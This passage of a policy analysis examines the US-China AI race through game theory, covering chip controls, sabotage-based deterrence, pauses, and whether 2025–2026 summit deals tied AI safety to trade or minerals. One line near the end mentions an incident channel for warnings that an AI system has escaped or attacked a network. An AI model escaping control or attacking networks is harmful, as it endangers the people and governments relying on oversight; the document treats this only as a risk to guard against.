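The type of hardware affects what happens if cooperation breaks down. Chips that only report their use would reveal a breach quickly, but both states would have large stocks of unrestricted chips to race with afterwards. Chips that block forbidden uses would prevent most breaches, but a state that found a way around the block could pull ahead while its rivals' chips were still restricted. Aarne and Petrie also warn about designs in which chips stop working unless several governments regularly approve new software. Any of them could withhold approval to extract concessions on other issues.

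The assumption that losing is as bad as a catastrophe makes agreements look more stable than they would be. If a state expects to survive defeat with some of what it values, racing is more attractive than it is under that assumption.

### Certificates, shared gains and sabotage

Some proposals would use trade to make countries adopt safety rules. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international body that would certify whether countries enforce common safety standards. Members would not import goods made using AI from uncertified countries or export specialised chips to those countries. This is participation linkage, which works only if members account for a large share of a country's trade.

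One objection is that the scheme covers civilian AI, while the most dangerous race may be for military power. Customs officers would also struggle to tell which goods AI had helped to make. The restriction on chips is easier to defend because military and civilian projects can use the same chips, so withholding them both punishes a breakout and slows it, which lowers q. But the threat weakens once a country can make good chips of its own, and withholding chips gives the country a stronger reason to learn how. Members also cannot stop a country from using chips they have already sold, unless the hardware needs regular permission to keep working.

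A second idea is to share the gains from advanced AI in return for restraint, so that losing the race matters less. Suppose a sharing agreement cuts the winner's advantage W from 1 to 0.7 in the model by Roussel and colleagues. For equal rivals, a mutual pause then becomes possible when the harm from a catastrophe reaches 0.8, rather than 1.6. If both rivals put the harm at 1.2, sharing turns a certain race into a stag hunt, in which each prefers to pause if it expects the other to.

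Such a promise would have to be kept only after someone had won, when the losers might have no way to enforce it. The security assurance given to Ukraine had the same weakness. States could instead share something from the start, such as revenue or access to finished AI services. Sharing chips or research would be riskier because it would narrow the gap between the two sides in the race, and in Gan's model close rivals have the least time to respond to a breach.

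A third possibility is to threaten a rival's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, any state that tried to build superintelligence would expect its rivals to derail the project through covert sabotage, then cyberattacks and, as a last resort, strikes on its data centres. Unlike a tariff, sabotage can stop a breakout before it succeeds. The threat may also be more believable than most, since a state that expects to be permanently dominated has little to lose by carrying it out.

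Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see several problems with relying on this threat:

- If companies learn to protect their systems against hackers and spies, only missiles will be left.
- A state could attack because it wrongly believes that a rival is close to success.
- Better algorithms and training methods that spread the work over many sites would eventually make large data centres a less useful target.
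- The threat deters only governments that already believe their rivals fear superintelligence enough to attack.

They reply in the proposal's defence that an unrestrained race could also lead to war, and that even temporary deterrence would give safety research more time. They do not decide which path is more dangerous. The strikes on Iran's nuclear sites suggest another drawback, because inspectors knew much less about Iran's uranium afterwards. A state that expected attacks on its data centres would also have good reason to hide them, which would make it harder to reach an agreement that relies on inspections.

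### Companies that ask to be slowed down

The companies building advanced AI face a similar problem among themselves. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter urging the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. The letter had 1,386 signatures by September, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support, while critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies from competition.

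A company might ask for a binding rule in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, so we cannot tell from these statements which game the companies are playing. In either game, a government can fine companies that break the rule, and it can require them to let evaluators examine unreleased systems as a condition of public contracts or permission to sell.

Slowing only domestic companies can backfire if a foreign rival keeps racing. Gan compared several rules in a scenario where an unrestrained race between two countries has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe.

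| What the leading country does | What the follower does | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Races | Races | 80% |
| Caps the monthly risk from its own development | Races | 97% |
| Lets researchers use only older AI models | Races | 87% |
| Spends 5% of computing power on advancing AI and 25% on safety | Races | 41% |
| Pauses for 12 months but continues safety research | Races | 29% |
| Pauses for 12 months but continues safety research | Does the same | 27% |
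| Pauses for 24 months but continues safety research | Does the same | 7% |

The first two rules slow the leader most when its systems are already very capable, which lets a less careful follower catch up at the most dangerous stage. An early pause avoids this. The leader can get most of the benefit of a one-year pause by pausing alone, so it has a reason to do so even without an agreement. A longer pause requires the follower's cooperation, because after 12 months the follower would overtake the leader.

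These results assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from both countries' projects, for example by using its AI for defence. If the follower's project stays dangerous until it is complete, the chance of catastrophe is 79% even with a joint 24-month pause. The choice of rule then matters less than whether the follower improves its own safety.

### If the dilemma lasts

The blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that the AI race will remain a prisoner's dilemma. Overfishing becomes less profitable as the fish run out, and climate damage becomes harder to ignore over decades of repeated decisions. A lead in AI does not similarly lose its value, rivals may not be able to see it, and there may be no further rounds once one competitor finishes.

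The post also rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons. A country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, but it may be unable to respond to a rival's superintelligence. Nuclear tests leave physical traces, whereas AI development happens inside data centres and is harder to verify. Governments had decades to build nuclear agreements but may have only years for AI.

The post's own counterargument is that the winner gains the prize only if it can control what it builds, and racing makes that less likely. But this deters only governments that believe it. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a government that puts the chance of losing control at 2% is in a prisoner's dilemma, even if its rival puts the chance at 30%. One such government is enough to prevent restraint. Evidence that both governments find credible would help more than a trade concession that is small compared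 with the expected prize.

Linkage can work even if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, since both issues in the trade and technology example were prisoner's dilemmas. It is a bigger problem if the race ends in a single decisive step. But countries have to build data centres and acquire chips long before that step, which leaves time for repeated checks and responses. Trade penalties are better suited to enforcing declarations and inspections during those years than to stopping a project a few weeks from success.

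## What have the United States and China tied to AI?

The United States and China are the main rivals in the AI race. In 2026 their leaders discussed AI safety at the same meetings as tariffs, chips and minerals. But these issues are linked only if at least one government makes a step on AI safety depend on what happens over trade, chips or minerals.

Agreements can coincide without any such condition. Suppose relations between two countries are good in half of all years. In a good year the chance of a trade deal is 80% and the chance of an AI deal is 60%, and in a bad year the chances are 20% and 10%. Even if the negotiators never connect the two subjects, they reach an AI deal in 50% of the years with a trade deal and in only 20% of the years without one.

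The evidence of linkage would be stronger if a text made action on one issue conditional on action on another, or if measures on both issues started and expired together. It would be strongest if a government reversed a step on one issue after the other side broke a promise on another.

### Chips for minerals in 2025

China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in strong magnets for cars, missiles and electronics. In April 2025, it responded to new American tariffs with tariffs of its own and began requiring licences to export seven of these metals. In May, the two countries agreed to lower their tariffs, and China promised to lift its other countermeasures (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win*, 2025).

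Washington stopped American companies from selling chip-design software to China when rare earths arrived more slowly than it expected. It allowed those sales again in early July, after a further agreement on rare earths. Later that month, the Trump administration said Nvidia could resume selling China the H20, an AI chip that the administration had blocked from export in April. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the chips were part of the deal on magnets.

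The two governments repeated the pattern that autumn. In September, the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms already on its restricted lists. Ten days later, China announced much wider controls on rare earths. Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping settled the dispute in South Korea at the end of October. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists each side's concessions separately, but their subjects and timing suggest these pairs.

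| China's concession | American concession |
|---|---|
| Suspends the rare-earth controls it announced in October | Suspends the rule on affiliates of restricted companies for one year |
| Acts against the chemicals used to make fentanyl | Cuts the tariff it had imposed over fentanyl by 10 percentage points |
| Suspends the retaliatory tariffs it had announced since March | Keeps its higher "reciprocal" tariffs suspended until 10 November 2026 |
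| Drops its retaliation over shipping | Suspends port fees on Chinese ships for one year |

The suspended rule on affiliates is the concession closest to AI, because the rule would have made it harder for Chinese companies to buy restricted American technology through subsidiaries. The United States gave up this security control for a year in return for minerals. The White House's list contains no promise about AI safety from either side.

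The exchange mostly undid measures the two governments had just taken. If either government imposed its control mainly to have something to trade away, the result was closer to what Oye called extortion than to an exchange, though both gave security reasons for their controls.

In December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a more powerful chip, if the US government received 25% of the revenue. Again, China did not have to promise anything about safety.

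The leaders' next deal, in Beijing in May 2026, was also about commerce. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists new boards to manage trade and investment, an initial Chinese purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft, and at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases through 2028, on top of earlier promises to buy soybeans. China also agreed to address American concerns about rare earth shortages, but the list does not mention AI.

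### What the Washington summit produced

AI safety became part of the economic talks in September. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) reports that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed AI during trade talks in New York on 20 September. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents that threatened national security. Because the same officials handled both subjects, the separate bureaucracies that Lipson saw as an obstacle to linkage were less of a problem.

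Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The table compares the results listed in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) with those in the American fact sheet, as quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026).

| Subject | Chinese list | American fact sheet |
|---|---|---|
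| Talks on AI risks and benefits | "AI Dialogue", next exchange in November | "Super Intelligence Dialogue", next exchange by November |
| AI incidents | A channel between the two governments | The same |
| Tariffs | An arrangement for a reciprocal reduction on $30 billion of goods | Agreed recommendations covering $30 billion of goods in each direction |
| Rare earths | Not mentioned | Work continues on American concerns about shortages |
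| Coal | Not mentioned | China plans to import at least 10 million tonnes a year in 2027 and 2028 |

AI and trade are separate items on the Chinese list, and the American wording on AI contains no condition about trade. Stan points out that the fact sheet does not define an incident. A government could therefore keep quiet about an accident in one of its laboratories and argue that it had not broken the agreement.

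The tariff cuts are small compared with what is at stake in AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they mostly cover non-sensitive goods, such as farm products and holiday decorations. In 2024, $30 billion was about 7% of American goods imports from China and about a fifth of goods exports to it. If each side cut its tariffs on these goods by 10 percentage points, importers in each country would save $3 billion a year at current volumes. Losing those savings would hardly deter a government that thought a lead in AI would make it dominant.

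The leaders also extended the trade truce by two months, to 10 January 2027. China's list describes this as extending the outcomes of the October 2025 talks, which suggests it covers the mineral controls and the affiliates rule as well as tariffs. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reports Bessent's view that China was on track with soybeans but behind on its other farm purchases. American officials also said rare-earth deliveries were falling short. A short extension lets the United States threaten to end the truce if deliveries do not improve, but neither government publicly made a similar threat over AI safety.

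### Shenzhen, three days after a new chip rule

On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls again. *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports that exporters would need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because Washington feared the chips would end up in China. Data centres anywhere would also need US licences to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China. Beijing condemned the rule and threatened countermeasures.

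Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. If China had made talks on AI safety conditional on no new chip controls, the meeting was an obvious time to enforce that condition. Instead, according to Bessent, the two leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Their agreement is fairly good evidence that China had set no such condition. But Xi was also hosting a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders and may not have wanted a public quarrel. China could also still retaliate later.

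The public evidence for the military agreement comes mainly from the American side. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that neither side should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved". The Chinese state news agency's account, in China Military's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but does not mention military uses.

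Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. An officer who approves a thousand targets in a minute takes part in the decision but may have no real control over it. President Joe Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen agreement extended that principle without adding a way to check compliance.

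Trump also told NBC that he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" for superintelligence but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

It is unclear whether the AI dialogue planned for November took place. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent said shortly before the summit that the two countries had established the dialogue and were setting up the incident channel. But neither China's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor the report of Bessent's remarks afterwards mentions a session. The Korea Times suggested in September that the promised exchange might just be the leaders' meeting. The leaders did discuss AI there, but their hour-long meeting also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran, so it was a poor substitute for technical talks between officials.

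### Which steps were conditional?

| Step | What it depended on | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| The US allows chip-design software sales again, July 2025 | Chinese exports of rare earths | Linked |
| The US allows H20 sales again, July 2025 | Rare-earth magnets, according to Lutnick | Probably linked |
| The US suspends the affiliates rule, November 2025 | China's suspension of its October mineral controls | Linked |
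| The US allows H200 sales, December 2025 | A share of the revenue | Not linked to a Chinese concession |
| Both agree to an AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | No stated condition | Shared agenda |
| The US tightens its chip rules, November 2026 | No stated condition | Unilateral |
| Both endorse human control of military AI, November 2026 | No stated condition | Shared agenda |

The two governments have therefore linked AI chips to minerals, but there is no public evidence that they have linked AI safety to anything. A private understanding is possible, but Bessent's statement that competition over AI would not affect the military agreement suggests otherwise.

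AI safety may still depend on trade indirectly. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and the trade truce made those meetings easier to hold. If the truce had collapsed in August and Xi had cancelled his visit to Washington, the AI channel might have been delayed, even though nobody had made it conditional on tariffs.

### Should chip access buy safety commitments?

A state that wants a rival to accept burdensome restraints may have to offer something in return, and the United States controls access to advanced computing power that Chinese AI companies want. Suppose that a year's access would be a gain of 3 for China and a loss of 2 for the United States, whose lead would shrink. Suppose also that a year of inspections at China's largest data centres would be a gain of 4 for the United States and a loss of 1 for China. If they trade access for inspections, each ends up 2 better off.

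It matters whether China buys chips or rents computing power, because chips it had bought would keep working after it ended inspections. Suppose the United States sells chips that work for five years, and China ends the inspections after one. China gains 15 − 1 = 14, and the United States loses 10 − 4 = 6. If the United States instead rents computing power to Chinese companies a year at a time, it can stop when China ends the inspections, and each side still gains 2 from the first year. The November rule could make this easier, since Washington could grant licences for large-scale rental and withdraw them after a breach. Chinese companies would have to accept the risk of Washington also withdrawing them over something unrelated to AI safety.

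The main objection to exchanging chips for inspections is that chip controls are themselves a safety measure. If the United States loses 5 instead of 2 from a year's access, the exchange leaves it 1 worse off. Bessent described America's technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. When the administration allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, a group of security experts and former officials urged it to reverse the decision. But exchanging chips for inspections would at least bring a security benefit, which exchanging them for soybeans or magnets does not.

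Trading away controls can also encourage the other side to create new things to bargain with. In 2025, China imposed new mineral controls, and the United States suspended a technology control to get them lifted. If China could get better chips in return for safety commitments, it might likewise withhold precautions it would otherwise take to protect itself.

The United States may have less to offer by easing its chip controls than it appears. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the best chip they can buy under licence, as they tried to develop their own. If they do not want that chip, the United States would have to offer a better one, which would reduce its lead more. Bessent also thought that Chinese chips were probably many years behind, in which case China still needs foreign ones. Chinese companies could need foreign chips and still order few H200s if Beijing is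 willing to accept weaker chips now to avoid depending on American ones later.

Another objection is that linkage would expose AI safety talks to every trade dispute. If the two countries had to renew their truce every two months and had a 90% chance of succeeding each time, the truce would have a 53% chance of surviving all six renewals in a year. An incident channel that ended with the truce would have the same chance.

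China has suspended security talks over unrelated disputes before. In August 2022, it cancelled several military dialogues and suspended climate talks after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In July 2024, it suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to Taiwan. Similarly, Carter postponed the Senate vote on SALT II after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

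These objections apply more strongly to some safety measures than to others. Both countries benefit from a warning that an AI system has escaped or attacked a network, and they need it most when relations are bad, so it makes sense to keep the incident channel separate from trade. Inspections and limits on development are demanding enough that China may want something in return. Trade concessions could be part of that, but a truce that the two governments can extend by only two months at a time can do little to help enforce a second agreement.

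The promise of human control over military AI would be hard to enforce by linking it to other issues, because a foreign government can rarely tell whether a person or a machine chose a target. A trade penalty, for example, would add little unless the two sides could first detect breaches.

### Washington, Beijing and everyone else

The two governments want different things from talks on AI. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy director, as saying that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". At the November summit, Trump also opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Washington publicly supports both a narrow channel for emergencies and tight controls on chips.

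Beijing presents the controls as part of the problem. Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the two countries should use their respective strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other. He also called for them to discuss rules and standards that could apply worldwide, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

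The United States would not loosen its controls in exchange for Chinese support for global rules, because it does not want those rules. It might value inspections or detailed reports about dangerous systems more, but neither government has publicly proposed trading them for chips.

Divisions inside the US government are a further obstacle. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that Bessent challenged Lutnick over foreign chip sales in a White House meeting. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, although the Commerce Department issued it. Bessent later played down the differences. In Putnam's terms, a negotiator who offered chips for inspections would first have to find out whether such a deal was in the American win-set.

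This rivalry does some harm to countries that take no part in the bargaining. Buyers in Singapore or Brazil, for example, may wait longer for chips because of a dispute between the United States and China. Those countries would also benefit if the two agreed on stronger safeguards.

*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), published in Singapore's main newspaper, quotes George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, who thinks easy deals on farm trade could build trust before harder talks on chips and AI. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press, whose report ABC News republished, that the emphasis on working-level talks and crisis channels suggested an effort to make stability more durable. Starting with easy deals could also make agreement on AI harder, because a country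 that already has the farm deal it wanted may be less willing to make concessions.

Chatham House, a policy institute in London, argued in 2026 that only a crisis may make wider agreement possible. Nuclear history gives this some support. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline and agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests within a year of the Cuban missile crisis. But a crisis can also set governments against each other. The United States and China blamed each other for Covid-19, and the treaty that followed the pandemic still lacks its annex on sharing pathogens and vaccines. Waiting for a crisis is also dangerous. If one in five major AI accidents were too severe to recover from, there would be a 20% chance that the first one left no opportunity to learn from it.

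Governments can prepare for a crisis without a trade deal by defining what counts as an incident, testing the AI channel and drafting inspection terms that they could adopt quickly. Bessent expects Trump and Xi to meet again in Miami in mid-December, when they may also decide what happens to the trade truce. If the truce ends in January and officials keep using the AI channel, trade and AI safety are separate in practice. If China instead stops answering, trade disputes will have disrupted cooperation on AI safety, even though neither government agreed to link the two.
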